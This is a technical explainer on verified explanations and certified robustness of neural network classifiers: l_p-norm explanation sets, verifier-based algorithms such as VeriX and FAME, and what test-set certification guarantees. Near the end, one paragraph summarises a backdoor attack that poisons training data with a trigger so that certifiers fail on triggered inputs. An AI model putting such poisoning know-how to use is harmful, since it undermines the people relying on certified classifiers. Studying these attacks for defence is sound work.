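| Norm and ε | One free | Two free | Three free | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1, ε = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | the empty set |
| l_2, ε = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.283 | 0.346 | the empty set |
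| l_∞, ε = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | the three pairs |
| l_0, ε = 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | all three features |

The class changes only if the fall exceeds 0.35. Under l_∞, each feature can change by up to 0.2, regardless of how much the others change. Under l_1, the changes to all features can add up to at most 0.2, so freeing more features doesn't let an attacker make a larger total change. The l_2 norm is in between. It limits the sum of the squared changes, so a given total change uses less of the limit when it is spread over several features than when it is concentrated in one. Under l_0, the limit is on the number of features that may change, and the one that changes can go all the way to 0.

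As long as no feature reaches the end of its range, k free features can lower the sum by at most k^(1 − 1/p) × ε. That is ε under l_1, √k × ε under l_2 and kε under l_∞, and the differences between these bounds grow with k. Suppose a classifier adds up 784 pixel values and an image is 5 above the threshold, with every pixel at 0.1 or more. Under l_2 with ε = 0.1, the sum can fall by at most 28 × 0.1 = 2.8, so the classifier is robust within that ball and the explanation is empty. Under l_∞ with the same ε, at most 50 pixels can be free, so every explanation must fix at least 734.

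When only one feature is free, l_1, l_2 and l_∞ give the same distance. The last threshold at (0.45, 0.45, 0.45) is therefore the same under all three norms, and all three features are necessary above ε = 0.35. Under l_2, the earlier thresholds are about 0.202 and 0.247. Under l_1, there are no earlier thresholds, because changing one feature by ε is as effective as dividing ε among all three, so the explanation changes directly from the empty set to all three features.

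For the same ε, the l_1 ball lies inside the l_2 ball, which lies inside the l_∞ ball. A set of features that guarantees the class under l_∞ therefore also guarantees it under l_2 and l_1, though it may contain more features than those norms require. The l_0 norm has no fixed place in this order. At (0.45, 0.45, 0.45), allowing one feature to change is the most demanding of the four cases in the table. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the classifier is robust to any change in one feature, so the l_0 explanation is empty, while the l_∞ explanation at ε = 0.2 must fix one feature.

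Shared budgets also affect the test that Refaeli and colleagues use for networks that add up the outputs of smaller networks. The test bounds each small network's output separately, allowing its inputs to change by the full distance ε. Under l_∞ this is accurate when the small networks have no features in common. Under l_1 or l_2, it isn't, because the small networks have to share ε. For example, the three-feature classifier is a sum of three one-feature parts. At (0.45, 0.45, 0.45) under l_1 with ε = 0.2, the test adds three falls of 0.2 to get 0.6 and requires two fixed features, although the true explanation is empty. A set that passes the test is still a correct explanation, but a non-empty result does not prove that an adversarial example exists.

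### What changes as ε grows

A ball with a larger ε contains every input in a ball with a smaller one. The guarantee of a weak abductive explanation must hold for every input in the ball, so a weak abductive explanation at one ε is also one at any smaller ε. A weak contrastive explanation needs only one suitable input, so it remains one at any larger ε.

Three features have eight subsets, counting the empty set. At (0.45, 0.45, 0.45) under l_∞, as ε passes the three thresholds, the number of weak abductive explanations falls from eight to seven, then four, then one, while the number of weak contrastive explanations rises from zero to one, then four, then seven. The two numbers always add up to eight because a set is weakly abductive exactly when its complement is not weakly contrastive.

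The number of distance-restricted abductive explanations, which are minimal sets, can fall as ε grows, although Huang and Marques-Silva wrote that it never does. In the table for (0.45, 0.45, 0.45), the three pairs are replaced by a single set of three when ε passes 0.35. Their own paper also contains a counterexample, a classifier with two features in which the only contrastive explanation at ε = 0.5 is the pair, while at ε = 1 each feature is one by itself. They use it to show that a contrastive explanation can stop being minimal. By duality, the same classifier has two abductive explanations at ε = 0.5 and only one at ε = 1.

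Izza and colleagues corrected the claim in 2024 by proving the result for weak explanations and giving examples where it fails for minimal ones. In one example, {x2} and {x1, x3} are both abductive explanations under l_1 at ε = 1, but only {x1, x3} remains one at ε = 1.5. In their introductory sentence, they still state that the number of weak explanations of both kinds never falls as ε grows, but their proposition shows that this is true only for the contrastive kind.

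Minimal explanations at different distances are still related by containment. An abductive explanation at a larger ε is a weak one at any smaller ε, so removing the features it no longer needs leaves an abductive explanation for the smaller ball. So as ε grows, the smallest abductive explanation never gets smaller, and the smallest contrastive explanation never gets larger. This fits the results for the heart disease patients, whose explanations roughly doubled in length once the free features could vary widely. Izza and his co-authors report that plain explanations often contain up to 65 to 75 percent of the features, while some of their distance-restricted ones contain as few as 15 percent.

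The rule applies to the smallest explanation, and a program that stops at the first minimal one may return a larger one. For example, the input (1, 0.05, 0.05) has a sum 0.1 above the threshold. At ε = 0.08 under l_∞, x1 can fall by 0.08 and each of the other features by 0.05. Fixing x1 alone guarantees the class, and so does fixing x2 and x3 together. At ε = 0.12, changing x1 alone can change the class, so {x1} is the only abductive explanation. A program could therefore correctly return two features for the smaller ball and one for the larger, so a shorter list at a larger ε does not mean that the input has become easier to explain.

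### Features that appear in no explanation

A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. Defining relevance with contrastive explanations instead gives the same set of relevant features. If a feature i is in an abductive explanation X, then X must hit some contrastive explanation only at i, because otherwise i could be removed from X. That contrastive explanation therefore contains i, and the same argument works in reverse.

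Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, applied this to adversarial examples. They consider features with discrete values, measure distance by l_0 and set no limit on it. They prove that if an adversarial example changes an irrelevant feature, another adversarial example changes only some of the same features and leaves the irrelevant one unchanged. This is because the changed features form a weak contrastive explanation, which contains a minimal one, and no minimal one contains an irrelevant feature. A minimal adversarial change therefore never includes an irrelevant feature, and every relevant feature is in at least one such change.

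One of their classifiers has three binary features and four classes. It assigns class 1 whenever x1 is 1, so x2 and x3 matter only when x1 is 0. At (1, 0, 0), the only explanation is {x1}. Changing all three features leads to class 3, but changing x1 alone is enough to change the class.

They use the result to criticise SHAP scores, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features and can give an irrelevant feature a higher score than a relevant one. Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two binary features and a numerical output. The output is 1 whenever x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, the output is 1.5 if x2 is 1 and −0.5 if x2 is 0. At (1, 1), changing x2 alone can't affect the output, because fixing x1 fixes it. But x1 gets a SHAP score of 0 and x2 gets 1/4.

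The scores are correct as SHAP defines them. They are averages over all inputs, including those where x1 is 0 and x2 does make a difference. But they would mislead someone who wants to know which features guarantee the prediction at (1, 1). Létoffé and his co-authors propose a version that keeps the Shapley formula but scores a set of features only by whether it guarantees the prediction. It gives a score of zero to irrelevant features and to no others. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) also defines relevancy in terms of explanations and uses l_0 for its adversarial examples.

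The result about minimal changes does not hold for the closest adversarial example under other norms. At (1, 0.05, 0.05), the only plain explanation is {x1}, so x2 and x3 are irrelevant. An attacker who changes x1 alone has to lower it by more than 0.1, but one who lowers all three features together can change the class by shifting each just over 0.033. The closest adversarial example under l_∞ therefore changes both irrelevant features, which cuts the distance to a third of that needed with x1 alone.

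Relevancy inside the ball corrects for this. At ε = 0.04 under l_∞, the only contrastive explanation is all three features together, so each of them is relevant. Above ε = 0.1, x2 and x3 become irrelevant again. Finding which features an attacker could usefully change within a given distance requires computing relevancy for that norm and ε, because the features relevant to the plain explanations can omit some of them.

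## How does a robustness checker compute an explanation?

A set of features is a weak distance-restricted explanation exactly when there is no adversarial example in the part of the l_p ball where those features keep their values. A verifier, a program that either finds an adversarial example or proves there is none, can therefore test any given set. With m features there are 2^m possible sets, so finding a minimal explanation requires a method for choosing which sets to test.

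### Freeing one feature at a time

Huang and Marques-Silva use the deletion algorithm, as do Wu and colleagues. It comes from work on finding minimal groups of contradictory constraints. The algorithm starts with every feature fixed, which always guarantees the class, and goes through the features in some order. At each step it frees one more feature and runs the verifier. If there is an adversarial example, it fixes the feature again; otherwise the feature stays free.

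At the input (0.45, 0.45, 0.45), the three-feature classifier changes class only if the sum of the features falls by more than 0.35. Under l_∞ with ε = 0.15, each feature can change by at most 0.15.

| Free features | Largest fall in the sum | Verifier's answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.15 | no adversarial example | x1 stays free |
| x1, x2 | 0.30 | no adversarial example | x2 stays free |
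| x1, x2, x3 | 0.45 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), with sum 0.9 | fix x3 again |

The algorithm returns {x3}. It never has to recheck a feature it has fixed. The adversarial example that led it to fix the feature changes only that feature and others that were already free, and those stay free until the end. Freeing the feature at the end would therefore allow the same adversarial example again, so the result is minimal.

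If the algorithm went through the features in the opposite order, it would return {x1}. The order can also change the length of the explanation. At (1, 0.05, 0.05) with ε = 0.08, both {x1} and {x2, x3} are explanations. If the algorithm frees x1 first, it has to fix the other two, but if it leaves x1 until last, it fixes only x1. Freeing the least influential features first helps keep the explanation short.

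VeriX, the tool that Wu and colleagues built, estimates each pixel's influence by changing that pixel alone and measuring how much the network's confidence drops. They compared ranking the pixels by this estimate with 100 random orders for each of ten handwritten digits, and the ranking almost always gave a smaller explanation. The ranking is still a rule of thumb, because pixels with little influence individually can matter a lot together.

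### What the verifier has to guarantee

Huang and Marques-Silva list three requirements for the verifier:

1. It must be possible to fix chosen features at their values in v.
2. Every adversarial example it reports must be real.
3. If an adversarial example exists, it must report one.

They call the second property soundness and the third completeness. Wu and colleagues use these terms differently. For them, a verifier is "sound" if it never declares a region safe when the region contains an adversarial example, which is close to the third property, and "complete" if it always recognises a safe region.

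If the verifier breaks the second requirement by raising a false alarm, the algorithm fixes a feature it could have left free, so the explanation is longer than necessary but its guarantee still holds. Breaking the third requirement can make the explanation false, because the verifier reports that a region is safe when it contains an adversarial example. But if the verifier returns "unknown", the algorithm can treat that answer as an adversarial example and fix the feature. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the result is then a weak explanation. A program that only searches for adversarial examples can't replace a verifier, because failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

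Suppose a verifier returns "unknown" whenever two or more features are free. At (0.45, 0.45, 0.45) with ε = 0.15, it proves that x1 can be free. It then returns "unknown" for x1 and x2 together, so the algorithm fixes x2. It does the same for x1 and x3, so the algorithm also fixes x3. The resulting explanation is {x2, x3}. Its guarantee is correct, because x1 alone can lower the sum by only 0.15, but it is not minimal, because fixing x3 alone is enough.

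At ε = 0.1 the classifier is robust at this input and the true explanation is empty, but using this verifier would still produce an explanation with the same two features. So a non-empty explanation from an incomplete verifier, unlike a non-empty minimal explanation, does not prove that adversarial examples exist.

### Fewer queries when the explanation is short

Deletion always takes one query per feature. QuickXplain, an algorithm from 2004 that Huang and Marques-Silva adapted to this problem, tests groups of features instead. Its first query frees every feature, and if there is no adversarial example, the explanation is empty. Otherwise it splits the features into two halves, fixes the first half and frees the second. If there is no adversarial example, none of the second half needs fixing. If there is one, it splits the second half again to find which features need fixing. It then searches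 the first half in the same way, with those features fixed.

At (0.45, 0.45, 0.45) with ε = 0.15, QuickXplain needs two queries, while deletion needs three. The first query frees all three features and finds an adversarial example. The second fixes x1, frees x2 and x3, and finds none, so the explanation is {x1}. At ε = 0.4, where the explanation contains all three features, QuickXplain takes five queries and deletion still takes three. QuickXplain's savings grow with the number of features. If exactly one of 1,024 features has to be fixed, QuickXplain finds it in 11 to 21 queries, depending on its position.

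These methods need only small changes to compute contrastive explanations. The deletion version starts with every feature free and fixes one at a time, freeing it again if no adversarial example remains. Izza and Marques-Silva, in their 2024 paper on contrastive explanations, use binary search instead. They put the features in a list and look for the shortest initial stretch that allows an adversarial example when all its features are free. The last feature in that stretch belongs in the explanation, and everything after it can stay fixed. They then repeat the search on the rest of the stretch, while the features already found stay free. With 784 pixels, each search takes about ten queries, so a contrastive explanation of five pixels takes about 60 queries at most.

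They also save work by starting from an adversarial example and searching only the features it changes. Running the binary search in parallel brought further large gains, and they report that the methods scale to large neural networks.

Deletion is harder to parallelize because each query depends on earlier answers. Izza and colleagues regard this as a major bottleneck for networks with thousands of inputs, where a single query can already be slow.

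### What an explanation costs compared with a robustness check

A robustness check takes one query, with every feature free. How long that query takes depends mostly on the network's ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. A typical verifier calculates a lower bound, over the whole region, on the gap between the predicted class's score and the highest score of any other class. If the bound is positive, the region contains no adversarial examples. If not, the verifier searches for one. If it finds none, it picks a ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative and splits the problem into two cases. This method is called branch and bound, and it produces up to 2^n cases for n units.

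For networks made of such units, deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete. A proposed adversarial example is easy to check, but every known method for finding one or ruling one out can take exponential time.

Computing a minimal explanation takes at most m robustness queries for m features, which is the bound Wu and colleagues give for VeriX. If each query takes a minute, a robustness check on a handwritten digit of 784 pixels takes one minute, and an explanation takes up to about 13 hours. Computing a minimal explanation can't be fundamentally easier than checking robustness, because the explanation is empty exactly when the classifier is robust.

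Finding the smallest explanation involves deciding whether there is a set of at most k features for which every input in the corresponding region has the same class. This decision problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable by guessing a candidate and checking it with an NP query. Most complexity theorists believe that this class is larger than NP. Testing every set of ten pixels out of 784 would take about 2 × 10^22 queries.

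A better method uses the duality between the two kinds of explanation. A program keeps a list of the contrastive explanations found so far, computes a smallest set of features that contains at least one feature from each, and tests that set with the verifier. If the set guarantees the class, it is a smallest explanation, because every explanation must contain a feature from each item on the list. If it doesn't, the verifier finds an adversarial example, which yields another contrastive explanation for the list. Wu and colleagues think such methods often take too much computation for large models with many inputs, so they designed VeriX to find minimal rather than smallest explanations.

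### Aircraft, digits and traffic signs

Huang and Marques-Silva tested the deletion algorithm on 45 neural networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has five features, five classes and 300 ReLU units. They picked three random inputs per network and computed an explanation at ε = 0.05 and another at ε = 0.1, with a limit of 4,800 seconds per query. Their verifier, Marabou, turns questions about a network into constraint problems. With only five features, QuickXplain would have needed more queries than deletion.

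Earlier methods could handle networks of about 20 ReLU units, so this was more than a tenfold increase. But those methods computed plain explanations, so part of the gain comes from the fact that the newer method solves an easier problem.

The explanation was empty for 22 percent of the inputs at ε = 0.1 and for 47 percent at ε = 0.05. Run times ranged from about two seconds to more than four and a half hours. Computing an explanation was usually much faster with a smaller ball. On one input where the network was robust at both distances, the time fell from 2,105 seconds to 3. But regions with more free features are harder to check, so a smaller ball sometimes took longer. For another input, an explanation with four fixed features at ε = 0.1 took 46 seconds, while one with a single fixed feature at ε = 0.05 took 1,111 seconds.

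At ε = 0.1, at least one query timed out for 29 of the 135 inputs, so for those inputs the result is guaranteed only to be a weak explanation. For 16 of them, the number of timeouts equals the number of features in the explanation, so every feature is there because the verifier ran out of time, not because it found an adversarial example. The networks may be robust at those 16 inputs.

Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to images with far more features. They used handwritten digits from MNIST, with 784 pixels each, and German traffic signs from GTSRB, with 1,024 pixels each. They set ε to 5 percent of the brightness range for digits and 0.5 percent for signs, and limited each query to 300 seconds. They also replaced Marabou's complete search with DeepPoly, an incomplete method that calculates bounds but never splits the problem into cases. The table gives averages per image, with the pixels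 checked in order of influence.

| | Pixels, complete | Seconds, complete | Pixels, incomplete | Seconds, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 180.6 | 175 | 330.8 | 106 |
| GTSRB | 357.0 | 854 | 385.2 | 858 |

The incomplete method cut running time by more than a third on digits, but its explanations were 83 percent larger. On traffic signs, it saved no time and its explanations were 8 percent larger. Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller size gap on traffic signs to the smaller ε, at which bounds alone can often settle a query.

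The incomplete method can also handle networks too large for complete search. On a traffic sign network with 106,416 ReLU units, an average query took 8.5 seconds and a whole explanation took about 8,770 seconds. This is very close to 1,024 times the average query time, as expected with the deletion algorithm.

Many of the pixels in the digit explanations are black background. They matter because white pixels there could make a handwritten 2, for example, look like a 0 or a 3. Wu and colleagues also varied ε for an image of a 0. At 5 percent, VeriX still had to fix some pixels, which roughly traced the shape of the digit. At 1 percent, every pixel was irrelevant because the network was robust at that image for changes of that size.

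Wu and colleagues also compared VeriX with Anchors, the sampling-based method. Anchors was much faster, at 13 seconds per digit and 26 per traffic sign, but its explanations were larger, at 495 and 558 pixels. When they replaced the rest of each image with parts of 1,000 other images, the prediction stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic sign explanations from Anchors. They list VeriX as 100 percent robust in the same table as these results, but that figure refers to changes within ε. Replacing the background goes far beyond ε, so VeriX's guarantee does not cover it.

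### Larger networks

VeriX+, a 2024 successor to VeriX, uses binary search to free batches of pixels. FAME, a 2026 method by Boumazouza and colleagues, frees many features at once without having to order them. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, also from 2026, presents a method that keeps the order but reduces the computation needed for the queries.

Testing features separately and then freeing all those that pass would be unsafe. At (0.45, 0.45, 0.45) with ε = 0.2, each feature can be free by itself, because it lowers the sum by only 0.2, but freeing any two allows a fall of 0.4 and changes the class. FAME avoids this by adding up the worst effects. For each wrong class i, a bound-propagation method gives a linear upper limit on how far that class's score can exceed the predicted class's score within the region. Let b_i be the value of this limit at v, and c_ij the most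 that feature j can add to it. FAME can free a set of features A when

b_i + Σ_{j in A} c_ij ≤ 0 for every wrong class i

The three-feature classifier has one wrong class, with b = −0.35, and each freed feature can add ε. At ε = 0.15, freeing two features brings the total to −0.05, still below zero, so FAME can free any two at once. Freeing three would bring it to +0.10. With ten classes there are nine such limits, one for each wrong class, and finding the largest set that respects them all is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. FAME therefore uses a greedy rule, repeatedly picking the feature that uses up the smallest share of its tightest limit. In a single round, this gave sets within nine features of the best possible on average, and it ran about ten times faster than an exact solver.

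The bounds are loose if they are calculated with every feature allowed to vary. FAME instead calculates them for regions where only a certain number of features may change, frees the features it can, and recalculates the bounds with those features free. When it can free no more batches, it tests the remaining features one at a time. The result is a weak explanation, which VeriX+ can reduce to a minimal one.

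Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on four small networks, using ε = 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. They left out images where the network was robust.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
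| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

On three of the networks, FAME alone found weak explanations smaller than the minimal ones from VeriX+. This is possible because a minimal explanation need not be the smallest. On the fully connected traffic sign network, FAME's explanations were larger, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller.

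They also tried a deeper network, ResNet-2B, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. At ε = 2/255, a single round of FAME freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476 and took about 32 minutes. The full procedure adds a last step that can only free more pixels, but they report a lower average for it, 241, so the two averages probably cover different sets of images.

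*Faster Verified Explanations* starts with binary search too, but switches to testing one feature at a time as soon as a single feature fails, because large batches of irrelevant features are rare after that point. It also reuses work between queries. Consecutive queries usually differ by one feature, so the verifier can start from the cases it split last time. To find an adversarial example, the program starts from the point that came closest in the previous search and varies only the newly freed feature.

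On a traffic sign network with 20 ReLU units, this cut the average time per explanation to 26 seconds, compared with 518 for plain deletion and 345 for binary search. The explanations stayed the same size. Most of the speedup came from the narrower search for adversarial examples.

In the same experiments, testing pixels in batches did not always save time. Binary search, which tests in batches, was a third faster than deletion on that network, where explanations had about 352 pixels. It was about a fifth slower on a network trained on photographs, which had 230,000 ReLU units and explanations of about 733 of the 1,024 pixels. When most pixels are in the explanation, nearly every batch fails and the program has to split it again.

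On networks of that size, most of the difficulty comes from queries that end in "unknown". The standard method fixes a feature after a timeout. *Faster Verified Explanations* proposes a different definition that puts such features in a separate group and leaves them free in later queries. This makes the region larger and adversarial examples easier to find. The final explanation consists of the unresolved features and those for which the verifier found an adversarial example. Fixing both groups still guarantees the class. The table gives averages over three images per dataset, with 60 seconds per query.

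| | Standard: pixels | With an adversarial example | Time | New definition: pixels | With an adversarial example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.25 | 452 | 0 | 4.0 hours | 457 | 207 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | 731 | 0 | 7.1 hours | 733 | 467 | 1.8 hours |

The standard method ran for hours on each image without finding an adversarial example, so its explanations don't show whether the network is robust on that image. Determining this with the new definition takes about a quarter to a third of the time.

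But an adversarial example found this way is weaker evidence about the individual feature. Suppose a classifier ignores x3, and freeing x1 and x2 together allows an adversarial example that the verifier fails to find in time. The program marks x2 as unresolved and leaves it free. If the verifier then finds the adversarial example once x3 is also free, the program counts x3 among the features with an adversarial example, even though x3 has no effect on the class. The paper calls these features "clearly decisive", but its definition does not guarantee that they are.

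### Do robustly trained networks have shorter explanations?

Developers can train a network to resist small changes to its input. If this makes the network robust at an input for a given ε, the explanation for that input at that ε is empty. At other inputs, greater robustness does not guarantee a shorter explanation. For example, a classifier that assigns class 1 when x1 is at least 0.35 has an l_∞ robustness radius of 0.1 at (0.45, 0.45, 0.45), and its explanation there at ε = 0.2 is {x1}. The three-feature classifier has a larger radius at the same point, about 0.117, but its explanations at ε = 0.2 contain two features.

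The experiments don't settle how often this happens in practice. The networks with 230,000 ReLU units were trained for robustness, and their digit explanations contained 452 pixels at ε = 0.25. Explanations for a network with 100 ReLU units and ordinary training contained only 83 pixels at ε = 0.2. However, the networks also differ in size and design, and timeouts account for all 452 pixels. Explanations for a traffic sign network with 100 units contained 287 pixels, compared with 352 for one with 20 units, even though the larger network's ε was twice as large. *Faster Verified Explanations* takes this as a sign that the larger network is more robust, but both had ordinary training. A proper test would compare two networks of the same design, one trained for robustness and one not, on the same images, at the same ε and with few timeouts.

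It would also have to report the robust inputs separately. Suppose half of a set of images have explanations of 10 pixels and the other half have explanations of 200. Robust training then makes the network robust at the first half, which reduces their explanations to 0 pixels, and doesn't affect the second half. The average over all images falls from 105 pixels to 100, but if the researchers leave out the robust images, as Boumazouza and colleagues do, the average rises from 105 to 200.

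## What does certifying a set of representative inputs guarantee?

A certificate covers one input and the l_p ball around it. People who rely on a classifier care more about the inputs it will meet later, so developers usually run a verifier on a test set and report how many inputs it certified. Suppose a classifier is both correct and certified robust on 600 of 1,000 test images. A developer might make any of three claims on this basis, and each needs different support:

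| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| No change within ε alters the class of this test image. | The verifier's proof for that image |
| The classifier is correct and certified on 60 percent of the test images. | 1,000 runs of the verifier and the true classes of the images |
| On future images, the classifier will be right at least 56 percent of the time, even if an attacker changes each one by up to ε. | A random sample, plus assumptions about the future images and their true classes |

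The last claim holds with 95 percent confidence and applies to future images on average. The developer cannot determine from any of the three claims whether the next image is safe.

### Certification in training, in evaluation and in use

Mangal, Leino and colleagues point out in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) that "certification" can refer to any of three stages in a classifier's lifecycle.

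Certified training prepares a network for verification. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. In adversarial training, developers search the ball around each training input for a bad point and reduce the loss there. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that this loss is only a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball, since a stronger attack might find a worse point. Certified training uses an upper bound, usually from interval bound propagation, which gives each input value a range of ±ε and calculates the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. The method is fast but loose. If two units both copy x1, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to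 0.2.

Oddly, training with tighter bounds tends to produce worse networks, apparently because tighter bounds make the loss harder to reduce. The best recent methods mix interval bounds with adversarial training. Melis and colleagues do this by having the network imitate a second network that had adversarial training. The mixture is no longer a true upper bound, so training this way proves nothing about any input, including the training inputs, and a verifier has to provide the proofs afterwards.

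Certification after training measures how robust the network is. Developers run a verifier on inputs they kept out of training, and they can let it run for hours.

Certification at the moment of use checks each new input before anyone acts on the prediction, so the verifier has to be nearly instant. Mangal and colleagues report that in 2021 the best general-purpose verifiers could take five minutes per input to settle up to 80 percent of cases on a small adversarially trained network. They conclude that certification is mainly useful when developers train the network for it.

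### Verified robust accuracy

Let t(x) be the true class of x, and let C(x) be 1 if the verifier proves that the classifier κ is robust at x for the chosen norm and ε, and 0 otherwise. The verified robust accuracy on a test set is the share of its inputs for which

κ(x) = t(x) and C(x) = 1

For a distribution D, such as all the images a camera will record, it is the probability that an input drawn from D meets both conditions.

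The condition κ(x) = t(x) matters because a classifier can be robust where it is wrong. A classifier that always gives the same answer is robust everywhere, but with ten equally common classes its verified robust accuracy is 10 percent. Some researchers report only the average of C(x), on which this classifier would score 100 percent. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021), for example, uses only this average when it defines certification before deployment.

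Verified robust accuracy also depends on the verifier, because an input counts only if the verifier completes a proof. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for six image networks, each with 10,000 test images and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Two of the networks classify CIFAR-10 photographs, with ε = 2/255 under l_∞:

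| Network | Correct and certified | Timed out | Correct and robust, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The wide network has lower verified robust accuracy than the other network but may be more robust. Across all six networks, verification timed out on 2,994 images. At 1,000 seconds each, these timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing time.

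### Why it is a lower bound on accuracy under attack

Mangal and colleagues prove a theorem that connects verified robust accuracy to what an attacker can do. The attacker may change each input by up to ε, may treat every input differently and may choose at random. The theorem has two assumptions:

1. Any two inputs that D can produce and that have different true classes are at least 2ε apart.
2. Around every input that D can produce, the true class is the same throughout the ball of radius ε.

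Under these assumptions, the verified robust accuracy on D is at most the classifier's accuracy on the attacked inputs, whatever the attacker does.

To prove this, take an input x that counts towards verified robust accuracy, and suppose the attacker moves it to x′. Since κ is robust at x, κ(x′) = κ(x). Since κ is correct at x, κ(x) = t(x). By the second assumption, t(x) = t(x′). So κ(x′) = t(x′), and the classifier is still correct after the attack. Every input that counts towards verified robust accuracy therefore also counts towards accuracy under attack, and other inputs may count as well.

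The paper's theorem uses a strict "less than", but its proof shows only "at most". The two quantities are equal, for example, when a classifier is correct and certified on every input, because both are then 100 percent.

The proof doesn't use the first assumption, which usually follows from the second. If two inputs with different true classes were at most 2ε apart, the point halfway between them would be within ε of both, so its true class would have to match both, which is impossible. This argument only requires the halfway point to be a possible input.

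The second assumption is necessary. Suppose a lender's policy is to approve applicants with an income of at least 30,000, but its classifier approves anyone with at least 29,000. With ε = 1,000, the classifier is correct and robust for an applicant with an income of 30,500. If someone changes the recorded income to 29,600, the policy requires a refusal, but the classifier still approves. If every applicant had an income of 30,500, verified robust accuracy would be 100 percent and accuracy under this attack would be 0 percent.

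However, the lender may care about the applicant's real income, not the altered record. In that case, the right answer is t(x), and the proof needs neither assumption, since κ(x′) = κ(x) = t(x). For photographs the distinction rarely matters, because a change too small to see does not turn a cat into a dog. Mangal and colleagues call their assumptions mild and cite evidence that the classes in standard image datasets are well separated.

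Testing with a fixed set of attacks instead gives an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack. This bound is the share of inputs that the model gets right even under those attacks, and it may fall when someone invents a better one.

### From 1,000 test images to future images

The theorem is about the distribution D, but a developer can measure verified robust accuracy only on a sample. Mangal and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as a way to get from one to the other. Suppose a developer draws n inputs independently from D and finds that a share q of them are correct and certified. With probability at least 1 − α, the share for the whole distribution is at least

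q − √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

For q = 0.6, n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the square root is about 0.039, so the lower bound is about 56.1 percent. With 10,000 inputs and the same q, it would be 58.8 percent. Hoeffding's inequality is slightly loose here. An exact binomial calculation gives about 57.4 percent for the 1,000 images.

The 95 percent describes the sampling procedure. If many developers each drew their own test set and calculated this bound, at most one in twenty would get a figure above the true share. Together with the theorem, the bound means the classifier's accuracy on future inputs from D is at least 56.1 percent under any attack within ε, unless the developer drew an unusually lucky sample.

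The bound does not establish whether the classifier is robust at a particular new input. If inputs to the three-feature classifier are uniformly distributed, it is robust under l_∞ with ε = 0.1 at 71.6 percent of them. A large test set would give a figure close to this, but the next input could be (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), where the classifier is robust, or (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), where it is not.

Certificates for individual test images rarely help with new inputs either. If a new input falls inside the l_∞ ball of radius ε around a certified image, it has the same predicted class as that image. But for 784-pixel digits with ε = 0.1, 1,000 such balls together fill at most about 10^−545 of the input space. A new input inside a ball also has a weaker guarantee than the certified image, because if it lies at distance d from the image, its robustness radius may be as small as ε − d.

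Hoeffding's inequality also requires independent draws and a classifier that the developer fixed before seeing the test results. Both conditions are easy to break. If the 1,000 images are frames from ten videos, with nearly identical frames within each video, the developer effectively has ten independent draws. With n = 10, the lower bound falls from 56.1 to 21.3 percent. If the developer tried 100 versions of the network on the same 1,000 images and kept the best, the bound has to hold for all 100 versions, which lowers it to 53.8 percent. If someone picked the images by hand, the inequality does not apply.

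### When future inputs differ from the test set

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 test images were taken by day and 200 at night. The model is correct and certified on 580 of the day images but only 20 of the night images, or 60 percent overall. If the camera later records equal numbers of day and night images, the expected share that are correct and certified falls to about 41 percent. If it records only at night, the share is about 10 percent. The certificates for the test images are still valid, but the 56.1 percent bound was for a different mix of images. The theorem covers an attacker who moves each input by up to ε, and going from day to night is a much larger change.

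Izza and Marques-Silva object to distribution-based claims for this reason. They add that developers have to infer the distribution from a tiny fraction of the input space, and that even a very unlikely input can occur. They also find certifying a fixed test set unsatisfactory, because people who knew all the inputs in advance wouldn't need machine learning. These are good arguments against treating a test-set figure as a guarantee for every input. No useful classifier with real-valued features can have such a guarantee. But these arguments don't affect the certificates themselves, or a statistical claim that states its distribution and confidence level.

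An attacker can also cause the shift. Lorenz and colleagues plant a backdoor in a network during training, either by supplying the trained network or by adding poisoned examples to someone else's training data. The backdoor responds to a trigger, such as a sticker on a traffic sign. Test images don't contain the trigger, so the verifier certifies the usual share of them. Once the attacker adds the trigger to real inputs, the verifier can no longer certify most of them. Poisoning 1 percent of the training data reduced the certified share by up to 95 percentage points, and existing defences against backdoors had little effect.

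### Checking each input as it arrives

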